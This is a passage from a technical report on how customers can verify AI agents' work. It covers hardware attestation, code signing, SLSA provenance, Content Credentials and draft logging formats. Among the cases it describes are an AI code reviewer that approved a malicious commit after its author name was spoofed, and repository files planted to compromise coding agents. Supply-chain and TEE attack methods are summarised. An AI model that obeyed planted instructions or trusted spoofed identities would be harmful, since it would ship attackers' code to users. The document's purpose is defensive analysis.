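Song objects that the customer of a closed model can't make these checks because it lacks the weights and the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each prompt. An auditor with access to both could make them. TOPLOC's perfect score also covers only the substitutions its designers tried, and a provider that knew the thresholds might look for a cheaper model that stays just inside them. If the hosting firm runs an openly available model for A, though, a statistical check on a random sample of the agent's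 calls would cost very little and would probably catch a switch to a smaller model.

### Who still has to be trusted

Hardware attestation adds far less overhead than a full proof and can cover the runtime as well as the model, but it requires trust in several companies. For AMD's system, *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what must be trusted: AMD, its firmware, its signature method and whoever physically hosts the machine. The host is usually the cloud company that also runs the server's system software, so B is expected to distrust that company's software but trust its staff not to tamper with the hardware. Trust is even more concentrated with Nitro, because AWS measures the code with its own system and signs the attestation documents under its own authority.

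The signature method is ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method now in doubt. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions instead. Intel plans to phase out SGX, its older TEE, in favour of TDX, its TEE for virtual machines, and to add post-quantum cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

Physical tampering has become cheaper. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers placed a small device between a server's memory and its sockets. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and both attacks used this to extract secrets. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the secrets extracted by TEE.fail included the key that certifies Intel TDX attestations.

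*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The device makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear, and the processor keeps using old data without detecting the loss. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate program and obtained a valid attestation document for it. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

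*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that runs entirely in software and extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can claim that the processor has up-to-date firmware when it doesn't.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 memory attacks by saying that these products were not designed to withstand physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues informed both companies before publishing DDRop. The chipmakers' position is consistent with their documentation, but cloud companies sell TEEs as protection from the cloud company itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could get the few minutes of physical access needed.

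If the hosting firm owns the server, the party B distrusts has all the access it needs to attack the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that a machine in a closely guarded data centre is harder to attack, so B might insist that the firm rent its servers from a large cloud provider. That isn't enough if B checks only the chip maker's certificate, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and then use the key on an ordinary computer to sign documents for any program. B would see a genuine certificate and the expected measurement. To exclude such documents, B also needs the cloud provider to confirm that the chip belongs to one of its machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes this kind of endorsement.

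## Software signing and build provenance for code written by agents

A measurement shows which program a machine loaded, but not who wrote the program or whether anyone reviewed it. Software publishers use signatures and build provenance as evidence of authorship and review. They designed both for code written by people and packaged by build services, but an agent may now do the writing and the packaging.

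Suppose company A has a second agent, which maintains a small JavaScript library for reading A's payment files. The agent changes how the library rounds amounts, a build service packages the new version, and A publishes it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Company B uses the library. Before installing the update, B can look at four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who makes it | What B can conclude |
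|---|---|---|
| Author line in Git | Whoever saves the change | Nothing, because it is unsigned text |
| Signed commit | Whoever can use a developer's key | Someone with access to the key approved this state of the source code |
| Signed release | Whoever can use the publisher's key | The publisher released this package, from whatever source |
| SLSA provenance | The build platform | The platform built this package from a stated version of the source |

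### Author names

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, stores an author and a committer with each commit. It takes both from settings on the programmer's machine, and one command changes them:

`git config user.name "Any Name At All"`

A coding agent inherits these settings from the person whose machine it runs on. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes 338 lines of code that Claude Code wrote and an open-source project merged. The description of the change disclosed Claude Code's role, but Git and GitHub's list of contributors credit kody-w, who learned of the merge weeks later. A commit can also falsely name an agent as its author. According to TanStack's account of the May attack on its packages, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker made a malicious commit under the author name "claude", with an invented address unconnected to Anthropic.

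SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports that in April 2026, researchers at the security company Manifold Security set the author name and email address on a malicious commit to those of a trusted developer, and a code reviewer built on Claude approved it. The reviewer's rules included automatic approval for "recognized industry legends". Under such a rule, the model's ability to read code hardly matters, because an attacker can get approval by entering the name of a developer the rule covers.

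The reviewer could instead have checked which account pushed the commit. GitHub authenticates that account and records it separately from the author line. This check would have exposed Manifold's commit, but the rule would still have been bad because attackers also steal trusted developers' accounts.

### Signed commits

A signature on a commit covers the files, the earlier history, the message and the author line. Nobody can change the author line afterwards without invalidating the signature, but the signer can put any name there before signing. If a developer has set Git to sign every commit and has unlocked the key, their agent's commits will carry the developer's signature too.

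GitHub's Copilot agent runs in GitHub's cloud and signs its own commits, so anyone who checks the signature can at least tell them from a developer's. The cloud vendor Tenki advises projects to require both signatures and reviews. A project that requires only signatures will accept an agent's signed commit even if nobody has read it.

The hash of a signed commit is also a less reliable identifier than people assumed. The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub’s “Verified” Commit Isn’t Unique* explains that the hash covers the raw bytes of the signature. With ECDSA, anyone can therefore alter the signature and get a commit with the same files and author but a different hash. A company that blocks a malicious commit by its hash could still let in an altered copy.

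### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Signing a release used to require a long-lived key. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?*, most teams found such keys so much work to look after that they didn't sign at all. Sigstore, the signing project that runs the Rekor log, uses a key that exists only briefly. For A's library, the steps are:

1. The build job gets an identity token from GitHub, which states the repository, the workflow and the branch. A workflow is a file of build instructions stored with the source code.
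2. The job generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate for the public key in the workflow's name. The certificate is valid for minutes.
4. The job signs the package's digest, or a statement that contains it.
5. Rekor records the signature and the certificate.
6. The job discards the private key.

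B later checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that it names A's release workflow, that the signature matches the package and that the log contains the entry. The certificate will have expired by then, so B also needs independent evidence of when the job signed the package.

This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who obtains the identity token while it is valid can get a certificate in the workflow's name. npm's "trusted publishing" accepts the same kind of token in place of a stored password, so a thief can also use it to upload packages.

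### SLSA's levels

SLSA 1.2 grades the build of a package and the handling of its source code separately:

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance | The source is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted platform produces and signs the provenance | The hosting system preserves the history of protected branches and attests each new version |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The hosting system continuously enforces the organisation's technical rules |
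| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to every change |

Build level 2 stops a stranger from passing off a package as A's, because the stranger can't get provenance from A's repository, but it doesn't stop someone who can influence A's build. At level 3, B relies on the platform's isolation instead of on every developer who has access to the pipeline. On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they didn't write, so B has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

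Agents complicate level 4 of the source track. If a developer's agent commits under the developer's name and a colleague approves the change, the history shows two people, even though the developer may never have looked at the code.

B doesn't want to check all this for every package it installs, especially since most packages depend on many others. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation. A verifier that B trusts checks the package's attestations against a policy, then signs a short statement with the package's digest, the policy, the result and the levels it confirmed. B needs to check only that statement. But B no longer sees the details, and a summary based on a weak policy can look much like one based on a strict policy.

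SLSA also has a draft *Build Environment track*, which would let B check the integrity of the machine that ran the build, much as measured boot does for a server.

### When the pipeline itself is compromised

The attacks on TanStack and Red Hat both produced malicious packages with valid provenance, but the provenance failed for different reasons.

At TanStack, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code with access to the main project's cache, which stores downloaded components for reuse. The attacker's code saved a poisoned 1.1-gigabyte copy of those components under the name the release workflow would look for. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

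Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow loaded the poisoned cache. The malware ran during the tests, read the identity token from the build machine's memory and published packages directly to npm. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, shows the provenance of one of them. In short, it contained:

```
repository   TanStack/router
branch       main
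workflow     release.yml
builder      GitHub-hosted runner
run          25691781302, attempt 1
```

Every line in the record was true, and the package did come from that run of the release workflow. But the tests had failed, so the workflow had skipped its own publishing step, and the record contained no reference to the pull request or the cache.

Even so, such attestations may be less accurate than SLSA says, because by Kurmi's account the malware can write the provenance statement itself and sign it with a certificate it obtains using the stolen token. The certificate is then the most reliable evidence, because Fulcio takes its details from GitHub's token, while the attacker could have falsified the rest of the statement. Level 3 addresses this by requiring the platform to generate or verify every field.

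The attestations helped TanStack's responders only a little. Outside researchers discovered the attack from the packages' contents, about half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared. The maintainers scanned all 295 of TanStack's packages to find the 42 affected, and did not trace the attack to the pull request until 21:30, more than two hours after publication. The run number in the attestations led responders to the log of the failed run, and it could also distinguish the malicious versions from earlier, legitimate ones with the same repository, branch and workflow. But an alert for failed runs might miss the next attack. TanStack considers it lucky that the payload broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have published quietly for hours.

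Short-lived certificates didn't help stop the packages either. They had already expired, so there was no key to revoke, and the signatures would continue to verify. TanStack had to ask npm to remove most of the packages because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how the Red Hat attacker, who had access to a maintainer's account, created temporary branches, put a counterfeit workflow on each one and used it to publish. This didn't require breaking into the release workflow or bypassing the main branch's protection, because npm checks only the organisation, the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the project has set one, the name of a deployment environment. npm therefore accepted a workflow called `ci.yml` on a branch that existed for a second. BoostSecurity inferred from the attack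 that Red Hat's project hadn't set an environment, which could have restricted publishing to the main branch.

Here the provenance contained the evidence B needed. For one package it listed the branch as `oidc-61fff775`, which is clearly not a release branch. A rule requiring the main branch would have rejected that package but accepted TanStack's. Better isolation would probably not have helped, because a level 3 platform would have run the counterfeit workflow as written and attested the result.

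The record was also much more useful to responders than TanStack's. npm removed the malicious packages and the attacker deleted the branches, but Rekor still lists the branch and commit each package was built from. Investigators could match these with GitHub's record of which account had pushed them. Neither record shows how the attacker got into the account. BoostSecurity suspects malware on the maintainer's computer but hasn't confirmed it.

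Part of the attack also left no provenance, because it never went through npm. The attacker added files to ordinary working branches, and these files would run a hidden program as soon as a developer opened the project in VS Code or Claude Code. The program worked offline. If A's agent had opened one of those branches, it could have been compromised before writing any code, and removing the bad packages from npm would not have prevented this.

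Provenance works against cruder attacks. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* describes malicious versions of Axios, another JavaScript library, that an attacker uploaded by hand with a stolen token. The malicious versions lacked the provenance that legitimate releases had, so a rule requiring it would have rejected them.

For packages that always build to the same bytes, B can also ask an independent party to build from the same source and compare the results. A clean rebuild of TanStack's code would not have contained the malware. For Red Hat's packages, the rebuilder would have had to start from the main branch, because the commit in the provenance was the attacker's.

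### Is an agent a build platform?

In a normal build, A's workflow file lists the steps, which B can read beforehand, and the platform follows them in an environment that other builds can't alter. An agent chooses its steps as it works. If it is told to fix the rounding, it might install a tool, rewrite a test, or try three approaches and keep one. The prompt is an input, but it doesn't determine the result. An agent with a command line can also change files and caches that later steps rely on, which is roughly what the TanStack malware did.

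The closest existing case is the self-hosted runner, a build machine that the software's producer supplies. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* treats these runners separately. The producer may control everything on such a machine, and an agent working on it may have that control too.

A can avoid most of the problem by treating the agent as an author. The agent writes commits, and a separate build service packages them. Build provenance then keeps its usual meaning, and questions about the agent fall under the source track. This would suit A's library, but many agents also run builds and publish the results themselves.

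ScopeBlind, Farley's organisation, proposed in issue 1606 on SLSA's tracker that SLSA recognise agent hosts as build platforms. ScopeBlind's tool protect-mcp signs a receipt for each tool call an agent makes. In ScopeBlind's example, an agent installs a package's dependencies, then builds and tests the package, but is refused when it tries to publish it because the policy requires a human for that step. ScopeBlind argues that the chain of receipts is a build log and maps each part to a field in SLSA provenance.

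Some of the matches are poor. The digest of the agent's policy takes the place of the digest of the build's configuration, but a configuration lists the steps to carry out, while a policy only limits them, so two agents under one policy could build different programs. The field for build inputs contains a hash of the tool call's arguments, which for `npm install` can be the same whatever the command downloads. ScopeBlind's example instead uses the digest of the lockfile, which would be a much better record because the lockfile lists exact dependency versions. As with any gateway, the refusal doesn't rule out another route to npm.

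The proposal also overstates which levels agent hosts can meet. ScopeBlind says they can meet level 2 today and could meet level 3 by keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant chip. But level 2 requires a hosted platform, and a developer's laptop isn't one. The chip would stop the agent from copying the key, but it wouldn't isolate the build or check what the agent had done to the workspace.

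razashariff, in *Proposal* (issue 1594), suggests a separate scale for agents:

| Agent level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The agent's code is signed, and its tool definitions are hashed |
| 2 | An automated build service made the agent and signed its provenance, and each tool is fixed to a particular digest |
| 3 | An isolated build made the agent, and its code, tools, model and configuration all have SLSA level 3 provenance |

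These levels grade the agent as a piece of software. They would help A choose an agent, but B would learn little from them about the code the agent writes, because a level 3 agent can still follow an instruction planted in a bug report. A also can't bring an agent to level 3 if A rents a closed model whose provider publishes no provenance for it. The tracker lists the proposal as done, but SLSA 1.2 has no agent levels.

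The developer arewm responded to that proposal by asking who would be making each claim, and drafted a build type for commits made by agents. It treats the commit as the product of the build and describes the agent's model, runtime, tools and sandbox rules, along with any work it gave to other agents. It also includes the network connections, files and processes that a monitor in the operating system's kernel observed while the agent worked. This is a better fit than ScopeBlind's mapping because it replaces the missing recipe with a record of what happened, and much of that record doesn't depend on the agent's account. B still couldn't rerun the process and expect the same commit.

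ScopeBlind-style receipts could be part of this record. tomjwxf (2026), in *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, originally proposed copying them into the builder's statement. arewm objected that a different party signs the receipts, and suggested including only their digest and location. The builder's signature then shows which receipts belong to the run but doesn't attest to their content. B checks the receipts separately, using the key of the program that allowed or refused each tool call. tomjwxf adopted the suggestion, and the third version of arewm's draft includes it.

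### Who signs a claim of AI authorship

The TODO Group (2026), an organisation for people who run companies' open-source programmes, lists information about code that SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore may not record. This includes whether AI wrote or changed the code, which model and instructions were used, how much human review the code received and who is responsible for it. The group's members have discussed an "AI bill of materials" to record this information alongside existing provenance.

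No single signer can answer all of these from its own observation. The agent's runtime has the instructions and knows which model it requested. GitHub knows who clicked "approve", but not whether that person read the code. Responsibility is for A to assign. The existing and proposed records differ mainly in who signs them:

| Record | Who signs | What the signer could observe |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated with Claude Code" in a change's description | Nobody | Nothing |
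| AI fields added to build provenance | The build workflow | The build, after the code was written |
| Patchwork's session statement | Patchwork, with a shared secret | The coding session |
| arewm's build type for agent commits | The platform that ran the agent | The agent's settings and what it did on the machine |
| Receipts for tool calls | A program that intercepts the calls | Each call and whether the policy allowed it |

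The AI fields in build provenance are the easiest to misread. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* adds them to a standard SLSA statement, which the build workflow signs through Sigstore. It rightly warns that text in a commit message can't establish who ran an automated build, but the workflow's signature doesn't establish who wrote the source either. If the workflow copies "written by Claude" from a commit message into the provenance, B can verify that the workflow recorded the claim, but the claim still rests on unsigned text.

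Patchwork defines the status of its statement more carefully, giving the predicate its own name and saying that it shouldn't be mistaken for part of SLSA.

*Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft proposal for naming contributors, similarly limits who can hold signing keys. People and organisations hold their own keys. A bot acting for one of them gets a restricted key and can countersign within the limits its owner has published. An AI model gets a name but no key, so it can be named in a description of the work but can't sign for it. This division is sensible because many customers may use the same model at once, and a signature in the model's name wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

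These records exist only if the agent works in an environment that produces them. If A's developer copies code out of a chat window and commits it by hand, none of the signers in the table detects the model's involvement, so B can't treat a missing AI label as evidence that a person wrote the code.

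## Content Credentials for documents and media made by agents

Code usually stays in a repository or package registry, where its provenance is easy to find, but reports and pictures are emailed, edited and posted on websites, often reaching people who don't know who made them. The main provenance standard for such files is Content Credentials, which normally embeds a signed record in the file. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version is 2.4, which covers common image, video and audio formats as well as PDF and Office documents.

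### How a credential is built

In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) calls a single credential a manifest. It has three parts:

- **Assertions** are statements about the file, such as which program created it and when.
- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a digest of each.
- **The claim signature** is a COSE signature over the claim.

If an assertion is changed, it no longer matches its digest in the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature. One assertion normally contains a digest of the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The manifest is usually inside the file it describes, so the digest leaves out the manifest's bytes.

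The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered". The signer is responsible for the created assertions. The gathered ones come from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form, and the signature protects them from alteration but doesn't make the signer responsible for them. The same is true of a file's ordinary metadata. A photograph's location tag, like the author line in a signed Git commit, can be wrong even though the signature covers it.

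When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. The new manifest refers to the earlier version as an "ingredient" and includes digests of the earlier manifest and the edited file. The program may remove some assertions from the earlier manifest, such as a photographer's name, but it must record the removal and keep the list of edits and the file digest.

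If the manifest gets separated from the file, a "soft binding" may help recover it. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a value computed from the pixels, sound or text, and it stays much the same when the file is resized or re-encoded. Either one can be used to look up the manifest in an online repository, if someone put a copy there. C2PA warns that attackers can remove or fake watermarks, and that fingerprint matches are only probable.

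The free checking website that C2PA recommends reports a credential as "valid" if it is intact, and as "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance programme that C2PA started in June 2025. Company A's agent software may well not be one of these products. Company B can still add A's certificate to a private list in its own checking software, similar to its key registry for payment files.

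A manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or its issuer revokes it, so a report that people will read for years needs a trusted time-stamp. All the signature methods in version 2.3 of the specification use RSA or elliptic curves, whose security is now in doubt. A C2PA explainer mentions support for post-quantum signatures only as a future addition.

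### How a manifest marks AI content

Each action in a manifest, such as creating or editing the file, can have a source type. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains four that matter here:

| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model generated all of it |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model changed or added to existing content |
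| `compositeSynthetic` | It combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the change |

An optional AI disclosure can name the model and describe how closely a person oversaw the work. The manifest can also mark which part of a file a model wrote, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section. It can list the prompt, reference images and settings as inputs. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data. An agent's prompt may also contain A's invoices, so A shouldn't embed it in a report it plans to publish.

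Version 2.3 added a way to embed a manifest in plain text as a run of invisible Unicode characters. Software that cleans up unusual characters would probably delete the manifest. The method also suits prose better than A's payment file, because stray characters after the data would make the JSON invalid. A would have to store that file's manifest separately.

### A report, an edit and a website

Suppose A's agent writes a PDF report on supplier payments and illustrates it with a chart from another company's image model. A's accountant then corrects a paragraph, and A posts the report on a website. Before the upload, the file contains two main manifests, shown here in shortened form:

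```
Manifest 1, signed by the agent's report software
  created      by AI, 09:00
  placed       chart, with the image service's own manifest
  file digest  <r1>

Manifest 2, signed by the PDF editor
  opened       the report above, whose manifest was valid
  edited       by a person, 14:00, section 1, paragraph 4
  file digest  <r2>
```

With the agent's version, a reader can hash the file and compare the result with r1, and can also verify the signature on the chart's own manifest. If the image service hadn't supplied a manifest, the report software could still have marked the chart as AI-generated, but the reader would have to rely on the report software for that claim. In both cases the mark concerns how the chart was made, so the reader still has to compare the bars with the payments.

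After the accountant's correction, the file matches r2 and no longer matches r1. The signature on manifest 1 still verifies, but the reader has to rely on the editor's record that the agent's PDF was intact at 14:00. If A kept the original, the reader can check it against r1 and compare the two versions. The words "by a person" are weaker evidence than they look, because the editor registers keystrokes and mouse clicks, which an agent operating the editor through its screen would also produce.

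The website then strips the metadata, so the checking tool finds no credentials. C2PA advises caution with files that lack credentials, but its explainer says that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has them. The explainer's advice is better here, because A's honest report now looks the same as one that never had credentials.

A reader might find manifest 2 again through a watermark or fingerprint. But the website has probably rewritten the file, so r2 won't match. Fingerprints are meant to match near-copies, so one might also match a copy in which someone has changed 10,800 euros to 19,800.

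| File | What a reader can check | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's PDF | Nobody has changed it since the report software signed it | The report software's account of how it was made |
| The edited PDF | Nobody has changed it since the editor signed it | That the agent's PDF was intact when the editor opened it, and that a person made the edit |
| The stripped PDF | Nothing | Everything |
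| The stripped PDF, with a recovered manifest | The signatures on the manifests | That this copy has the same text and figures |

To confirm the figures in a stripped copy, the reader needs the signed file from A.

### A claim by the maker's tool

The signing key normally belongs to the software or hardware that made or changed the file. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, describes the signature as coming from that product's vendor. The extension lets a named person or company prove control of an identity and document their role in the work. Without the extension, A's report has signatures from three products but none from A.

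These three signatures fall at different points on the scale of signer positions, which runs from the agent itself to an independent witness. The image service signs on its own servers, so the hosting firm that runs A's agent can't forge a credential for the chart. The report software runs inside the agent's runtime, so its credential is no more reliable than anything else the runtime signs.

A separate attester that observed the PDF leaving the runtime could sign its digest without relying on the report software. But it couldn't distinguish a paragraph the model wrote from one the agent copied from an email, whereas the report software might be able to. A careful recipient would want both records. C2PA (2024) has also asked for comments on adding remote attestation of the signing software and its device to credentials.

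### The Nikon Z6III

The maker's tool can sign a false origin even when nobody has stolen its key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera that could attach Content Credentials to photographs. Within about a week, a user named Adam Horshack had found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the steps:

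1. Copy a raw image file from a camera without C2PA support onto the Z6III's memory card.
2. Use the camera's multiple-exposure function to blend that image with a neutral one, such as a black frame.
3. The camera saves the result as a new photograph and signs it with a valid certificate.

The signature verified and the cryptography worked as designed, but the camera had treated every image produced by its multiple-exposure function as its own photograph.

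Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it revoked the certificates it had issued, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. New firmware alone wouldn't have been enough because pictures already signed through the flaw would still have validated, as Horshack pointed out in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon said the credentials on their images could no longer serve as proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

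Even then, revocation worked only where checking tools looked for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images, and PetaPixel concluded that a complete solution would require changing the checking tools.

An agent's report software could fail in the same way. If it marks every PDF it saves as its own creation, the agent can open someone else's PDF, save it again and get a valid credential with a false history. The software has to track what it generated and what it was given, and record anything it was given as an ingredient. Horshack's trick used one overlooked camera function, and an agent with a command line has many more ways to bring in a file.

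### Objects and chains of action

Some people doubt that media provenance is the right starting point for agents. In *Trust by design*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Wee (2026) argues that watermarks and authenticity checks work well for static objects, but that establishing what an agent did, and under whose authority, requires verifying a chain of actions, tool calls and delegated permissions.

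The standard's definitions support this. An "action" in C2PA is an operation on a file or stream, such as creating it or applying a filter. If A's agent reads an inbox, or asks for a payment and is refused, there may be no file for a manifest to describe. C2PA's July paper on AI content covers models, prompts and edits in detail but has no example of a tool call or a permission.

The format may still be worth extending, because much of an agent's work ends in a file and a manifest can already list the inputs to a model. The manifest for A's report could list the invoices and the currency service's reply as inputs, with a digest of each. The specification also allows anyone to define new assertions without C2PA's approval. A could add one with the digest and location of the action receipts behind the report, as arewm's draft does for agents' commits. Since other parties sign those receipts,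 the assertion belongs on the "gathered" list. Checking software that didn't recognise the assertion could ignore it and still verify the rest.

Attaching a manifest that points to the receipts seems worthwhile for reports and pictures that reach the public, because some editors and websites can already read manifests. It wouldn't refute Wee, since the evidence about actions would come from the receipts rather than the manifest. For payment files between two companies that have already exchanged keys, a signed in-toto Statement does the same job more simply.

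### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some AI-generated content to be identifiable as such. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which its duties apply. They fall on different companies:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI systems | Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect |
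| Companies that use such systems | Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest |
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI |

The Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June. The code sets out practical ways to meet the marking and labelling duties. It is voluntary, so a company may comply by other means, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance, according to its summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

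For A's report, the companies that provide the language model and the image model are responsible for the machine-readable marks. If A publishes the report to inform the public on a matter of public interest, A must also label the text. The Act exempts text that has been through human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. An accountant's correction to one paragraph might not count as a review of the whole report.

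A source type in a manifest is a machine-readable mark, but one careless upload can remove it. A provider that relied on that mark alone would have trouble arguing that its output stays detectable. A watermark in the chart would probably survive the upload.

Article 50 doesn't require evidence of who released a file or whether anyone altered it afterwards. A correctly labelled report could still contain a wrong account number. Article 12 separately requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs.

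## Draft record formats for agents and the legal duty to keep logs

Several new formats for recording agents' actions cite the AI Act's logging rules as a reason to adopt them. Five of these, all from 2026, are individual Internet-Drafts, like Farley's receipt format. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless the author renews it, and the IETF does not endorse it. The author may list "SCITT" as the working group and "Standards Track" as the intended status on the front page, but these labels reflect only the author's hopes for the draft.

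*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record of a whole agent session. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines a format that covers only consequential actions, such as payments and contracts. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) each define a signed record of a single action. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) defines a single file containing a session's log and a program for checking it.

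### Where the drafts stand

Four of the five drafts were still current in early December. The conversation format expired on 29 August, and Birkholz and colleagues issued a new version dated two days later. Toraman's draft runs until 16 February 2027 and Stone's until 8 March. Mih's June version runs until 21 December, and a newer one was out by July. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October and appears to have lapsed.

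All five are individual drafts. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form an IETF working group on auditing agents, with the conversation format as a candidate solution. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) renewed a related proposal in September, but it is also an individual draft.

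The SCITT group was also unsure how much of this work to take on. According to the IETF's slides for the July 2026 meeting, the group's chairs offered three options: finish the current documents and wind down, write a new charter, or keep a registry of record formats that other groups could use. Mih suggested that the group adopt only what the formats have in common, which is the method for turning a record into bytes, an identifier and a log entry. Mih's own format would stay an individual draft. Seven parties had tested their systems together at a hackathon, and each had worked out the common method separately. One found "the hard way" that the log entry had to hash the identifier's bytes rather than its hexadecimal text. A company that adopts any of the five formats now should expect the details to change.

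### The five formats compared

| Draft | What it records | Who signs | Where the record is stored | How a refused action appears | What it doesn't claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | A session's prompts, replies, tool calls and visible reasoning | Whoever produces the record | Preferably write-once storage; a transparency log is possible | Tool results have status and error fields | Its stated goal is to show that the record matches what happened |
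| Emirdag | One consequential action | The operator | An independent custodian's log | No status for it | That the action was correct or legal |
| Toraman | One action at a control point | The issuer of the receipt | With whoever holds it; a transparency log is optional | In the verdict field | That the agent was right, its inputs were true or the effect occurred |
| Mih | One action and the decision on it | The producer, in the agent's name | The producer's ledger; a transparency log is optional | As a record of its own | That an action took effect just because the agent sent it |
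| Stone | A session's tool calls | Whoever makes the file, if anyone | In the file itself | At most as text in an error field | That the log is true, its times are right or the key belongs to a known party |

The strongest claim concerns the conversation format. A slide for an IETF meeting in March says the format will provide cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove that, because an incomplete record can be signed just as well as a complete one. The draft also includes plans for remote attestation, which could at least show which recording software ran.

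Toraman moved in the other direction. The August revision describes a receipt as a record of what an agent "was recorded as doing at the governed boundary", rather than simply what it did. The first version had also used the phrase "real-world outcome". Reviewers on the SCITT mailing list pointed out in July that this covered three separate claims. For company A's payment, they would be:

1. A named accountant approved this exact payment before the agent sent it.
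2. Company B's system reported that the payment had succeeded.
3. The money reached the supplier.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The revision requires the verifier to report a separate result for each, so nobody has to remember a caveat from the specification. Toraman's companion draft describes a way to check the third when the payment is recorded on a public ledger. This wouldn't help with an ordinary bank transfer, because A would need the bank's records.

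Toraman also makes a narrower claim about public logs. Emirdag writes that the SCITT architecture guarantees that two recipients can't see different versions of a log. Toraman correctly points out that an offline recipient can't be sure of this from a log's signed proof alone, because it also requires consistency proofs and monitoring. Toraman's software is also unfinished and doesn't yet produce every field required for registration in a SCITT log.

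### A custodian outside the operator

In Emirdag's design, the hosting firm signs the records but doesn't keep the only copy. When A's agent sends a payment, the firm's software captures the action, removes personal data, signs the record and submits it to an independent custodian. The custodian links it to the agent's previous record:

chain hash = SHA-256(digest of the record, previous chain hash, time of the action, agent's identifier)

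It rejects a record that is out of sequence or whose stated capture time is more than 300 seconds before submission. Otherwise, it stores the record and returns a signed log receipt.

The custodian can't tell whether the record is true, because the hosting firm wrote every field in it. But the firm has to commit to its version of events early. After the theft, it can't change the account number in its log, and any record it invents to cover itself will have an admission time after the theft. An operator that keeps only its own log could alter or backdate its records.

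Emirdag also argues that a gap in the numbering would expose a suppressed record even if an attacker had taken over the capture software, but this is true only if the missing record already had a number. Software that never records the payment gives the next action the next number and leaves no gap. A would have to compare the chain with B's records to find the missing payment.

The draft states that the operator and the custodian can invent or remove anything if they collude, and that the guarantees are void if one company fills both roles. It requires a custodian with no financial interest in the agent's behaviour, so A, not the hosting firm, should choose and pay the custodian.

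### Recording the actions that a gate stopped

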